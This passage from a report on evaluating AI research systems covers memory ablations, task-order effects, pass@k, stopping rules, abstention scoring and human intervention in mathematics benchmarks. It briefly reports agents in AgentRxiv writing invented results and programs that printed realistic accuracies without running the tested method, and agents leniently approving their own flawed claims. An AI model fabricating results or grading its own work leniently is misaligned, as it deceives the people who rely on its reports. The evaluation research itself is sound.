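Luo describes Kosmos as a research system that keeps a structured store of research summaries and links the statements in its reports to publications or analysis notebooks. These links are useful because stored findings can be wrong, and experts judged about a fifth of a sample of Kosmos's statements inaccurate. To find out whether the store improves the research, an evaluator has to test the system without it or with a simpler replacement, because a description of the store doesn't show this.

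Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, tested a research system with and without an archive of reports written by AI agents. The system wrote forty reports in a row, all about improving the accuracy of a small model, GPT-4o mini, on 500 mathematics problems. Before each report, it read five earlier reports from the archive and five public preprints. The best technique the system found raised the small model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. Without the archive, the best results levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8% after about ten reports.

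The difference between 78.2% and 73.8% is 22 problems out of 500. Each figure is the highest of many scores on the same problems, so luck probably inflates both. Three further runs by a single laboratory (the paper's name for one complete copy of the system) averaged 77.4%, so luck is less likely to explain the whole difference. The models are old, so the experiment is more useful as an example of method than as a measure of how archives affect current systems.

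AgentRxiv also shows how a shared archive can spread errors. Some reports contained invented results, and some programs printed realistic accuracies without running the method they were supposed to test. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. Without such checks, later reports could build on a false result in the archive.

When three laboratories shared the archive, they reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single laboratory had needed 23. Their best technique scored 79.8%. But together they wrote 120 papers and spent about $280, while the single laboratory wrote 40 and spent $92. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra work, so a fairer test of sharing would give one laboratory the same total budget.

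*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a machine-learning research system with and without its shared record of past work. Ten specialist agents worked to improve the training of a small language model under strict limits on size and time. They normally saw a record of earlier hypotheses, code changes, scores and crashes, but in the ablation they saw only the current best score. Each version ran 200 trials from the same starting score of 1.0810, where lower is better.

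| | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Valid improvements | 16 | 3 |
| Best score | 1.0731 | 1.0774 |
| Trials that exceeded the evaluation time limit | 19.0% | 61.5% |

The system without the record made its last improvement at trial 75 of 200. It found fewer than a fifth as many improvements as the system with the record, but its total gain was almost half as large, so the record appears more important when an evaluation counts improvements than when it measures total gain.

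Ning and colleagues attribute the difference in time-limit failures to the record, which told the agents that the best version was already close to the limit. But in another of their tests, ten agents with identical instructions had the record and still exceeded the limit in 59.0% of trials, so the record may have helped mainly in combination with specialist roles. Each version also had only one run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

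*YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) tested a system that writes complete machine-learning papers. The system normally keeps a lasting record of its hypotheses, evidence, failed approaches and the tests each hypothesis has passed. In one ablation, each stage received a short summary instead. For ten tasks, four AI judges scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Model | Overall score with the lasting record | Overall score with a short summary |
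|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.20 | 2.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.45 | 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.05 | 4.10 |

The loss hardly affected the writing. Clarity scores fell by at most 0.33 points, while soundness scores fell by between 0.7 and 1.5. A reader who judged the papers by their prose could easily have missed the damage. But ten tasks is a small sample, and the judges sometimes saw only part of the code and logs. The software that decides what the system does next also reads the record, so the ablation affected the system's control as well as its memory.

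Ning and colleagues left the best score in memory and Woo and colleagues left a summary, so neither experiment removed memory completely. The experiments measure the benefit of a full record over a limited one, which is probably the choice most builders of research systems face.

### When one task changes the next

Memory that carries over between tasks makes a score harder to interpret. Ordinary benchmarks assume that the result on one task doesn't affect the result on another. A system that keeps lessons from earlier tasks breaks this assumption. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a programming example in which a repair rule learned from bugs at the edges of a range later enters the prompts for sorting tasks, where it may not apply.

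Here is an imaginary case with three tasks:

- The system always solves task A, and stores a rule from it.
- It solves task B only if it has the rule.
- It solves task C only if it doesn't have the rule, because the rule leads it astray.

The score then depends on the order:

| Order | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | C, A, B | 3 |
| A, B, C | A, B | 2 |
| A, C, B | A, B | 2 |
| B, C, A | C, A | 2 |
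| C, B, A | C, A | 2 |
| B, A, C | A | 1 |

If its memory were wiped before every task, the system would solve A and C and score 2. Its average score with memory over the six orders is also 2, so memory does not help on average. But an evaluator who used only the order C, A, B would report that memory raised the score from 2 to 3, and one who used only B, A, C would report that it lowered the score from 2 to 1.

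Real agents show the same effect. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran four agents with memory on the same 50 tasks in two orders, three times each. The agent with the best average performance in one order came last in the other. In the main experiments, on programming and tool use, later experience could also undo earlier gains. On the programming tasks, four of eight memory systems did worse than the same base model without memory, even when most of the preceding tasks should have helped.

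Dependence also makes a result less certain than it looks. Suppose that a system has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 tasks. If the results are independent, the standard error of its score, a measure of how much the score varies by chance, is about 9 percentage points. Now suppose that the results within a sequence tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The variance of the average is then

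p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where p is the chance of success and n is the number of tasks. With ρ = 0.1, the standard error doubles to about 18 points. The 30 tasks then provide only as much information as about eight independent ones. To reduce this uncertainty, an evaluator has to run more sequences from a fresh start, because adding tasks to the same sequence helps very little.

The same problem affects repeated attempts at one task. The calculation for 52 plain runs in the last section assumed that the runs were independent. If a file from the first run is still available in the second, the system may continue the earlier work or repeat its mistake.

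### Wipe, copy or measure

Wiping all memory before each attempt makes the attempts independent again, provided the wipe includes files, saved programs, shared archives and any memory a company keeps with the user's account. This is the best choice for measuring how often a system solves a new problem with no memory of earlier work. It is less suitable for a system that people use with months of stored notes, because it tests a version they never use.

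An evaluator can instead start every system from the same stored state and restore a fresh copy before each attempt. The attempts are then independent given that state, and the test is more like joining a project already under way. Choosing the state is difficult because notes that one system wrote may suit that system better than its competitors, much as a harness can suit one model better than another. The evaluator also has to check that the notes don't contain answers to the test.

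If the claim is that a system improves with experience, the evaluator has to let its memory grow over a sequence of tasks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compare each system with a copy of itself that starts every task without memory. The gain on task t is

gₜ = (score with memory) − (score without memory)

Comparing a system's scores with and without memory prevents a strong model from getting credit for learning when it would have done just as well without any experience. Dividing the average gain by the largest possible gain makes it possible to compare different kinds of task. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

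Asawa and colleagues repeated each sequence five times, possibly in different orders. One sequence has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables change names and formats halfway through, so a system also has to notice when its old knowledge no longer applies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its full history in context and no special memory software, had the highest average gain across six kinds of task, at 25.4%.

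They conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but the evidence is mixed, and the best kind of memory may depend on the model. With GPT-5.4, the full history gained 20.1% and a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a notepad gained 9.4% and the full history gained 6.2%, although the margins of error overlap.

A large gain can also come from a poor starting point. On the database questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without memory often scored zero, so much of the measured gain came from avoiding complete failure. Reporting the scores with and without memory alongside the gain would make this visible.

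The memory and no-memory versions must also attempt the same tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against scoring a memory system only on tasks for which it has a relevant record and then comparing it with a system tested on a wider or harder set. It recommends testing at least three versions and mentions the raw record of earlier work as a control. If a system does as well with the raw record as with lessons distilled from it, the distilling has added nothing.

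Measuring learning takes many attempts. Running twenty tasks in five orders, with and without memory, requires 200. If research tasks last days and need expert graders, an evaluator may only be able to run a sequence of four or five related questions.

### Resuming someone else's work

Research projects often outlast a single run, and another system or person may have to take over. Luo considers the difficult case to be a project that fails, changes direction and is resumed weeks later by a different system or person. XScientist stores failed branches and past decisions for such handovers. But Luo's experiments test whether the stored records remain intact and checkable, not whether anyone can successfully continue from them.

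The closest tests come from software engineering. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding agents, froze their files and had another model take over. It combined 181 interruption points from 75 tasks with four views of the earlier work and three successor models, for a total of 2,172 takeover runs. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six successor models on 1,039 tasks. A structured record of the earlier work helped every model find the relevant evidence, but it helped only most of them continue the work. A test that measured only whether the successor could find information would therefore have overestimated the record's benefit.

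*MemoryArena* (2026) tests memory over several sessions by using later steps that cannot be determined without information from earlier ones. An evaluator could do the same in research, for example by giving an experiment's exclusion criteria only in the first session.

An AI system keeps its stored files through a pause of several weeks, but its surroundings may change in that time. A software library may get a new version, a password may expire, or somebody may publish the lemma that the project was trying to prove. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that tests of long-running work include outdated observations, expired credentials and tasks that should be cancelled. Evaluators can introduce such changes in an afternoon instead of waiting weeks. The paper also recommends separate tests of whether a system can recall, trace, correct and delete what it has stored.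 To test correction, an evaluator could retract one stored finding during the pause and see whether the system revises the conclusions that depended on it.

A shadow evaluation could be adapted to test takeover in research. The evaluator would interrupt a run halfway, save its complete state and continue it in four ways, each with the same remaining budget:

| Who continues | What they receive | What the comparison shows |
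|---|---|---|
| The same system | Its complete state | How well the work would have gone without interruption |
| The same system | Only the written record | What the record leaves out |
| A different system | Only the written record | Whether others can use the record |
| The same system, starting afresh | Only the question | Whether the record was worth having |

A different company's model probably couldn't use hidden reasoning of the kind that helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so a system that depends on such reasoning might do well when uninterrupted but badly in a handover. The fresh start, in which a successor receives only the question, matters because a record can pass on mistakes as well as progress. For example, a successor that read the TabPFN agent's notes might accept the agent's conclusion that no method could work, while one without the notes might try something new.

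## When should a run stop, and what counts as an attempt?

The imagined run on graphs could end when the internal checker accepted a draft or when twelve hours had passed. Real runs also end in other ways, and each affects the score differently.

| How a run ends | What the score then depends on |
|---|---|
| Time, tokens, money or turns run out | Where the evaluator set the limit, and how well the system paces itself |
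| The internal checker accepts a result | How strict the checker is |
| The system submits early or gives up | The system's judgement of its own work |
| A person ends or extends the run | That person's judgement |
| Something crashes | How the evaluator counts crashed runs |

A limit can make a system's score understate the quality of its work. In Vals AI's *Proof Bench*, a model has 40 turns to write a proof and gets a grade only if it submits one. The harness counts the turns, gives warnings over the last ten, and makes submission the only available tool on the final turn, but many models still run out of turns. DeepSeek V4 proves nearly everything it submits but scores near the bottom because it almost never submits. Its score reflects its failure to finish more than the quality of its proofs. The agents in the shadow evaluations instead stopped too early, with more than half of their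 model credits unspent.

When an internal checker ends the run, its strictness matters a great deal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a very strict rule for olympiad mathematics. The model writes 128 proofs and checks each 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks return a readable score and every readable score is 1. If none passes, the model revises the best ones, for at most eight rounds in all, and then returns the proof it ranks highest.

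In an ablation of their harness, Ansatz, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had agents judge their own intermediate claims instead of sending them to a separate checker. The agents rejected only 3 of 831 claims. A fresh checker later reread 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. After this review, the team also withdrew one of the seven problems the agents had counted as solved. The 206 claims were not a random sample, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than one in ten.

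A short calculation shows what a lenient checker does to a run. Suppose that each draft is right with probability p, and that the checker accepts a right draft with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The run ends at the first acceptance. The chance that the accepted draft is right is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

If 10% of drafts are right and the checker accepts 90% of right drafts and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted draft is right 67% of the time. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong drafts, the figure falls to 33%. A larger budget doesn't improve either figure, because the run ends at the first accepted draft, whether it is right or wrong.

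### Changing the rule after seeing the results

An evaluator who sets the stopping rule after seeing results can raise a score without improving the system. If the evaluator continued until the system succeeded, any system with some chance of solving each problem would eventually score 100%. Running a test twice and reporting the better result has a smaller effect. On a ten-problem test, a system that solves each problem half the time would average 5 correct on one run, but 5.9 on the better of two.

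Ansatz's results on First Proof's problems show how this can happen. On the second batch, each problem had a limit of six hours, with a short extension if needed. Ansatz fully solved eight problems, as judged by its own checker. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues then removed the limit for the two failures and let Ansatz continue from its stored work. It solved one of them, raising the total to nine. The two continuations used 338 million tokens, compared with 584 million for all ten original runs. On the third batch, Ansatz again solved eight problems within the limit and a ninth after the team removed the limit for the other two.

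Nine is a reasonable estimate of what Ansatz can do with more time, because the eight early successes would probably have ended the same way if all ten problems had had the longer limit from the beginning. But it would be unfair to compare that nine with the score of a system that had to stop. First Proof gave its own entrants one attempt per problem. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues disclose the continuations, and for the third batch they count lifting the limit as an intervention by the operator. Reporting eight and nine together, each with its limit, would let readers choose the fair comparison.

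### How repeated attempts raise a score

As in the earlier calculation for 52 plain runs, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success in one attempt. Evaluators call this chance *pass@k*, so pass@1 is the chance of success in a single attempt. A system with a pass@1 of 10% has a pass@20 of about 88%.

In practice, p is unknown and evaluators estimate pass@k from recorded attempts. Suppose that a system made n attempts at a problem and c of them succeeded. An evaluator could have drawn k of those attempts in C(n, k) ways, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In C(n − c, k) of these draws, every attempt would have failed. The standard estimator is therefore

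pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, if 2 of 20 attempts succeeded, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − C(18, 5)/C(20, 5) = 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 45%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the first formula gives 41%, and on average this shortcut underestimates the true value. The estimator needs at least k recorded attempts, so an evaluator can't use it to predict the result of a hundred attempts from ten.

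The evaluator also has to calculate pass@k separately for each problem before averaging. Two systems with the same average can respond very differently to more attempts:

| | One attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every problem has a 10% chance of success | 10% | 88% |
| One problem in ten always succeeds, and the rest never do | 10% | 10% |

An older result on FrontierMath Tier 4 falls between these cases. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 problems, once through a website and once in its standard harness. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so they had four in common. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, two independent runs would have had about one in common and solved about eleven in total.

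### Who chose the successful attempt?

A report that a system "solved the problem in 20 attempts" could mean that at least one attempt was right, that the system submitted a right one, or that a person found a right one among the twenty. These can be very different achievements. Here is the imaginary system from above, with drafts that are right 10% of the time and a checker that accepts 90% of right drafts and 5% of wrong ones:

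| What the evaluator reports | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| A single draft is right | 10% |
| At least one of 20 drafts is right | 88% |
| The system stops at the first draft its checker accepts, within 20 drafts, and that draft is right | 63% |
| An expert who never makes mistakes reads all 20 drafts and picks a right one | 88% |

When the system chooses, it also submits a wrong proof nearly a third of the time. The expert has to read up to twenty proofs to avoid this, and that work should be reported with the result. OpenAI's staff, for example, chose among several attempts for some of the company's First Proof submissions.

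Evaluators can separately test selection by the system and selection by people. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Si and colleagues compared three groups of 49 research proposals: ideas from researchers, AI ideas chosen automatically, and AI ideas reranked by a person. Comparing the two AI groups shows what the human choice adds. The study still favoured the AI, because the AI generated many ideas to choose from, while each researcher contributed one.

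The internal checker can help the system choose what to submit without deciding its grade. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, lets a system use its own checker during the search. Three separate calls to GPT-5.5 then judge the submitted proof, and at least two must pass it. A system therefore can't raise its grade by having a lenient checker approve its mistakes.

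Who chooses the draft to submit matters much less when the proofs are in Lean, because the system can check every draft and submit a correct one without help.

### FrontierMath Erdős: two problems or five?

FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean in this way, and its results show how much the definition of an attempt matters. The official rules give each model one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. An attempt ends when Lean accepts a proof or disproof, or when the model reaches $300 or 72 hours. Of the five models Adamczewski and Bloom tested, GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74, about infinite graphs, for $218 in 15 hours, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none of the conjectures.

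Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Both totals are correct. One attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 limit, produced two solutions out of 68, and repeated attempts with more money brought the total to five. Epoch AI treats only the first result as a benchmark score. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution under the official rules costs about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. The official run must have cost more than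 this suggests because of the pricing error described earlier. The 65 attempts that reached the limit cost over $35,000 in total.

The extra attempts also show that Astra's chances of success were concentrated in a few conjectures. Fourteen of the 20 attempts in the table succeeded, but all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. Across these 61 conjectures, about 7% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, Astra would have solved about twelve or thirteen conjectures at least once, instead of five. This comparison is rough because the budgets and setups varied.

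However, a few failures don't show that a conjecture is out of reach. Most of the 56 had only two to five attempts, and a system with a 30% chance of success per attempt fails three times in a row about a third of the time. Some of the 56 may therefore be within Astra's ability at a similar budget.

People and AI systems have since solved many more of the 68 conjectures. Epoch's list for the benchmark, which updates Adamczewski and Bloom, had 17 solved on October 29, 2026, counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The list separates solutions found in official runs, which are the only ones that count towards a model's score, from those found in Epoch's other attempts or by outsiders. The 17 solutions are what Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator", because the failures, as with OpenAI's ten results,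 are mostly unreported.

The new solutions also complicate later comparisons, since future models may learn them in training. Epoch suggests removing conjectures solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. If the training data included the solutions from August onwards, this would remove every conjecture that Astra solved and reduce its score to zero. A later model could then beat Astra by solving one remaining conjecture, even if it could not solve problem 74 by itself. Evaluators who shrink the set should therefore also report the original scores.

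### Plotting success against spending

A single limit gives one point on a curve. If the evaluator records what each success cost, a run with a generous limit also provides estimates for smaller ones. The costs in the table above give these results for the two conjectures that Astra solved every time:

| Spending limit | Problem 74 solved | Problem 126 solved |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 of 6 attempts | 0 of 4 |
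| $150 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| $250 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

With a limit of $300, one attempt at each problem would solve both, but with $150 it would solve only half a problem on average. Halving the budget would therefore have cut the expected score on these two problems by three-quarters, which the official score of 3% doesn't show. The numbers are small and the agent's setup varied, so the exact relationship between budget and score is uncertain.

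A curve also shows reversals, such as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in the engineering tests, that results at a single limit would not show.

The success rate at $600 on such a plot should use only attempts that had at least $600 available, because an attempt that stopped unsuccessfully at $300 provides no evidence about what would have happened at $600. Even this rate would be too high for the whole set of problems if the evaluator gave larger budgets only to promising ones.

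Systems may also work differently when told they have less to spend. Because of the pricing error in FrontierMath Erdős, Astra's budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 remaining when it had really spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that Astra might have paced itself differently with accurate information. A few runs under the smaller limit would show how far the estimated curve can be trusted.

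### When a system should give no answer

A wrong proof can waste days of an expert's time, so evaluators may want systems to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. Whether abstention makes sense for the system depends on the marks. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstention earns nothing. If the system's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

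q − (1 − q)L = q(1 + L) − L

This is positive when q > L/(1 + L), so the system should answer only above that threshold.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The first row describes the usual practice, which Tier 4 also follows. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes recording abstention as a separate outcome that the system has to choose, instead of treating it as a missing answer.

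Some tests also give marks for a good decision to abstain. If abstention earns A points, the threshold rises to (L + A)/(1 + L). A system could collect these points by refusing everything. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, reduces this risk by grading the reasons for abstaining. An agent that declines to propose a hypothesis can earn up to 83.3 points out of 100, but for full credit it has to engage with the finding in question, respect the evidence, cite honestly and show that it knows the earlier work.

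Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that correctness scores in the third batch of First Proof ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as correct and an unsubmitted problem scoring zero. If every wrong proof had scored −1 and every right one 1, a system should have submitted a proof only when its chance of being right was above 50%. Partly correct proofs can lose less than a full point, which lowers the threshold.

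Anthropic's Siege left problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 unsubmitted, and three of its five submitted solutions (60%) were correct. GPT-6 Astra alone and ProofCouncil submitted solutions to all ten problems and got 70% and 90% right, so leaving out five problems did not make Siege's answers more reliable than theirs. It may still have helped Siege's score. If each wrong solution lost a full point, Siege would have 3 − 2 = 1 point, but it would have −4 if it had also submitted five wrong proofs. The scores don't show how many of the five omitted problems it would have got right.

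The negative marks also had no effect on First Proof's headline results, which counted only problems solved. A wrong proof and an unsubmitted one both added nothing to that count, so a developer who wants the best headline result should let its system submit everything. An evaluator who wants systems to abstain has to include the penalty in the main ranking and tell developers beforehand.

Even a well-designed penalty for wrong answers works only if the system can judge its own chances of being right. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. A system that believes it has a 60% chance of being right, when the true figure is 40%, will answer and lose 0.2 points on average each time. Reporting both the share of all problems solved and the share of submitted answers that were right would separate such overconfidence from a lack of ability. DeepSeek V4's results on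 *Proof Bench* would look poor on the first measure and excellent on the second. The evaluator should also record why an answer is missing, since the system may have run out of turns or decided not to submit.

In FrontierMath Erdős, Lean rejects wrong proofs, so a system can't lose points for one, and continuing a run costs only money. Apart from Astra's successes, every official attempt by the five models ran out of budget. Stopping early on hopeless problems could have saved much of that money without changing the scores.

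### Runs that crash or time out

Evaluators also have to decide which runs count as attempts when they calculate a success rate. Luo notes that research systems are hard to compare partly because developers differ in how they treat failed and incomplete runs. In one experiment, for example, the original AI Scientist started with 51 ideas and completed 38 papers. An average review score for those papers measures the quality of the finished work but leaves out the quarter of the ideas that never became papers.

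A run that reaches a time or spending limit set by the test should always count as a failure, because the limit is part of the task. A crash caused by the system's own harness should also count against the system, as with the timeouts in *h1*. If the evaluator's equipment failed, the crash provides little evidence about the system, and Adamczewski and Bloom leave such crashes out when they count their additional attempts on the Erdős problems.

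Leaving out crashed runs can still bias the result, because hard problems take longer and so give runs more time to crash. Suppose a system would solve 8 of 10 easy problems and 2 of 10 hard ones if no runs crashed, for a true score of 50%. If half of the hard runs crash, including one that would have succeeded, the score on the remaining runs is 9 out of 15, or 60%.

Rerunning every crashed attempt from the beginning avoids most of this bias, as long as the evaluator does so whether the attempt was going well or badly. If reruns are too expensive, the evaluator can report a range. With 6 successes, 9 failures and 5 crashes in 20 runs, the success rate would be 30% if every crashed run had failed and 55% if every one had succeeded. Ignoring the crashes gives 40%, which is only one possibility within that range.

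## How should human intervention be recorded and measured?

Restarting a crashed run from the beginning is a human intervention, but it adds nothing to the mathematics. Telling the system which lemma to try next may add a great deal. An evaluator therefore needs to record what people contributed as well as how often they stepped in. In the imagined run about graphs, people could have contributed in these ways:

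| What a person does | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the question | A judgement that the question is worth asking | Asks whether all the roots are real |
| Words the question | Definitions, background, sometimes a likely method | Writes "prove or disprove" and attaches two papers |
| Supplies an idea | A step that the system had not found | Explains how graphs in several pieces reduce to connected ones |
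| Steers away from a dead end | A judgement about which approach deserves more time | Tells the system to give up on induction |
| Reports an error | The location of a fault, and perhaps its cause | Points out that a lemma fails for disconnected graphs |
| Selects among attempts | Knowledge of which draft is best | Picks one of four drafts for the expert |
| Repairs or writes up | Missing details, clearer arguments | Rewrites a paragraph before the expert sees it |

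The record should include the choice of question because it can decide the outcome, even though it comes before the run and so falls outside this report's definition of human intervention. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025), a case study of one proof, proposes similar categories for future work, including breaking up the problem, supervising the process and correcting errors.

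The kinds overlap because, for example, the wording of a question can contain an idea. When the mathematician Gergely Bérczi took a problem to Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, he attached a note with the known methods and a possible direction from his earlier experiments with another AI system. A prompt can also contain general know-how. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt OpenAI published for one proof included tricks engineers had discovered for getting chatbots to work on mathematics. Evaluators should therefore classify a message by its content, regardless of its stage in the run.

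### Why a count misleads

A case in *AI co-mathematician* shows how much one human message can matter. Marc Lackenby gave the system an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of questions about groups. One of the system's reviewing agents suggested a method of proof, and the system wrote it up, but a reviewer found a gap and the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read the rejected draft, thought the strategy very clever, and realised from the reviewer's criticism that he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the correction, and the system wrote a complete proof.

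Without that message, the run would have ended with a proof that the system had rejected. But Lackenby might never have found the strategy without the system. His hint was also a response to the system's criticism of its own work, so crediting either with the whole result would be wrong.

Now suppose that a run stops a hundred times and a person types "continue" each time. Later, the person gives one hint that raises the chance of success from 5% to 60%. The hint is one of 101 interventions, but leaving it out would cost 55 percentage points. A script could have sent the other hundred messages with the same effect. The quantity that matters is

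effect of a message = P(success with the message) − P(success without it)

where both probabilities start from the same saved state of the run.

Requests to continue are harmless only if the person sends them by a fixed rule. If an expert types "continue" after bad drafts and stops after a good one, each request signals to the system that the last draft wasn't good enough. Neither the number of messages nor their length is a good measure of how much a person helped. After a system has spent a week trying to prove a statement, a person can tell it in one word that the statement is false.

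The amount of help a model needs also depends on its harness. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance to prove the Manin constant conjecture in number theory when it worked without a harness. In the Rethlas harness, with a separate program as the checker, the same model proved it given only the statement. One problem doesn't show how often a harness can replace a person, but this result suggests that software could send some of the messages people now send, such as those returning a faulty draft for another try.

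### OpenAI's entry to First Proof

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research as the first batch of *First Proof*. Anyone could work on them for about a week before the solutions appeared. According to the project's website, an AI should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or content, or for help in isolating the core of a problem. The organisers did not enforce this or grade the answers, and participants kept their own records of human involvement.

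OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training. It solved problems 9 and 10 first and, in the company's estimation, at least three more as training went on. OpenAI described the process as having "limited human supervision" and disclosed what its staff had done:

- They sometimes suggested that a later version of the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
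- After feedback from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed material between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

The suggestions to retry a strategy may have been the most important help. The strategies apparently came from the model's own attempts, but staff recognised the promising ones and carried them from one version of the model to the next, in effect serving as the system's memory. In the shadow evaluations, agents were weak at the kind of judgement needed to recognise promising strategies.

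The effect of the expert feedback is harder to assess. OpenAI says the feedback was meant to make the proofs easier to verify. A request for clarification may contain no mathematics, but the model can still learn from it where a proof is weak. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, their report on Google DeepMind's entry. They think a proof might still count as autonomous after such a request if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the person added no mathematical ideas. But they point out that only an expert would know which points to ask about.

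Google DeepMind's entry also shows how much human selection can add. Its staff ran Aletheia with two base models and did not interact with either during the test. They then chose one preferred solution per problem, and they acknowledge that these choices drew on their own expertise.

| | Problems judged correct | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia with the first base model | 2, 5, 9, 10 | 4 |
| Aletheia with the second base model | 2, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 |
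| Preferred solution for each problem | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 |

Five of the seven experts judged the solution to problem 8 correct. Feng and colleagues claim that there was "absolutely no human intervention" in generating the solutions, and their account supports this. However, the score of six also depends on choices people made afterwards. The scores of four and five better reflect what Aletheia would submit by itself.

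The interventions don't make OpenAI's proofs any less correct. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, used their system Archon to translate OpenAI's proofs of problems 4 and 6 into complete Lean proofs. Archon translated the proof of problem 6 by itself and needed a one-sentence hint for problem 4. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's arguments were sound, but it doesn't show how much the staff contributed to them. Publicly available models also solved problems 9 and 10 in the organisers' tests, which is some evidence that OpenAI's model needed little help with those two. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, notes that a nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed.

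Nobody can now measure the effect of the staff's help on the other problems. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, OpenAI's researchers did not keep clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI later added an appendix of example prompts, but they are only meant to simulate what the staff typed. The Stack also reports that the company had developed a way to prompt the model without human help, but had tested it on only one of the proofs. OpenAI called the work a fast sprint and acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

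Other entrants intervened too. Howlett describes submissions that seemed to come from week-long conversations with an AI. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos draw the lesson "One prompt isn't enough" from their own attempt, and they put "AI-solved" in quotation marks when describing their two results.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google and OpenAI together appeared to have solved eight problems at least partially, while everyone using public models had solved three in total. The organisers couldn't tell whether the companies had better models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Mohammed Abouzaid said that the organisers would have to run any non-public model themselves, because otherwise "it's not clear what we're testing", so they ran the later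 batches themselves. Abouzaid and colleagues compare the first two batches and describe the systems' autonomy as "Not verified" in the first and "Near-guaranteed" in the second.

Because of this control, the second batch admitted only systems built on publicly available models, so an unreleased model like OpenAI's could no longer enter. The control also covered only the runs, so the people who build a harness can still put years of mathematical experience into its prompts.

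### Checking a claim of "essentially no human intervention"

Ju and colleagues make a much stronger claim than OpenAI did. They report that Rethlas solved a problem D. D. Anderson posed in 2014 about rings, a basic structure in algebra, and that Archon turned the solution into a Lean proof with "essentially no human intervention". The team asked Rethlas to look for either a proof or a counterexample, and it found a counterexample after about 45 minutes. Archon then wrote some 19,000 lines of Lean in about 80 hours.

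The paper says that the only human intervention in Archon's work was downloading paywalled articles, which required no mathematical judgement. But its description of the system mentions other human work. Experts prepare the references at the start of a project, with the agent's help. The team also found that Archon wasted less time when they told its planning agent to follow the steps in trustworthy references. People then reviewed a simplified version of the formal statement to make sure that it expressed the right theorem.

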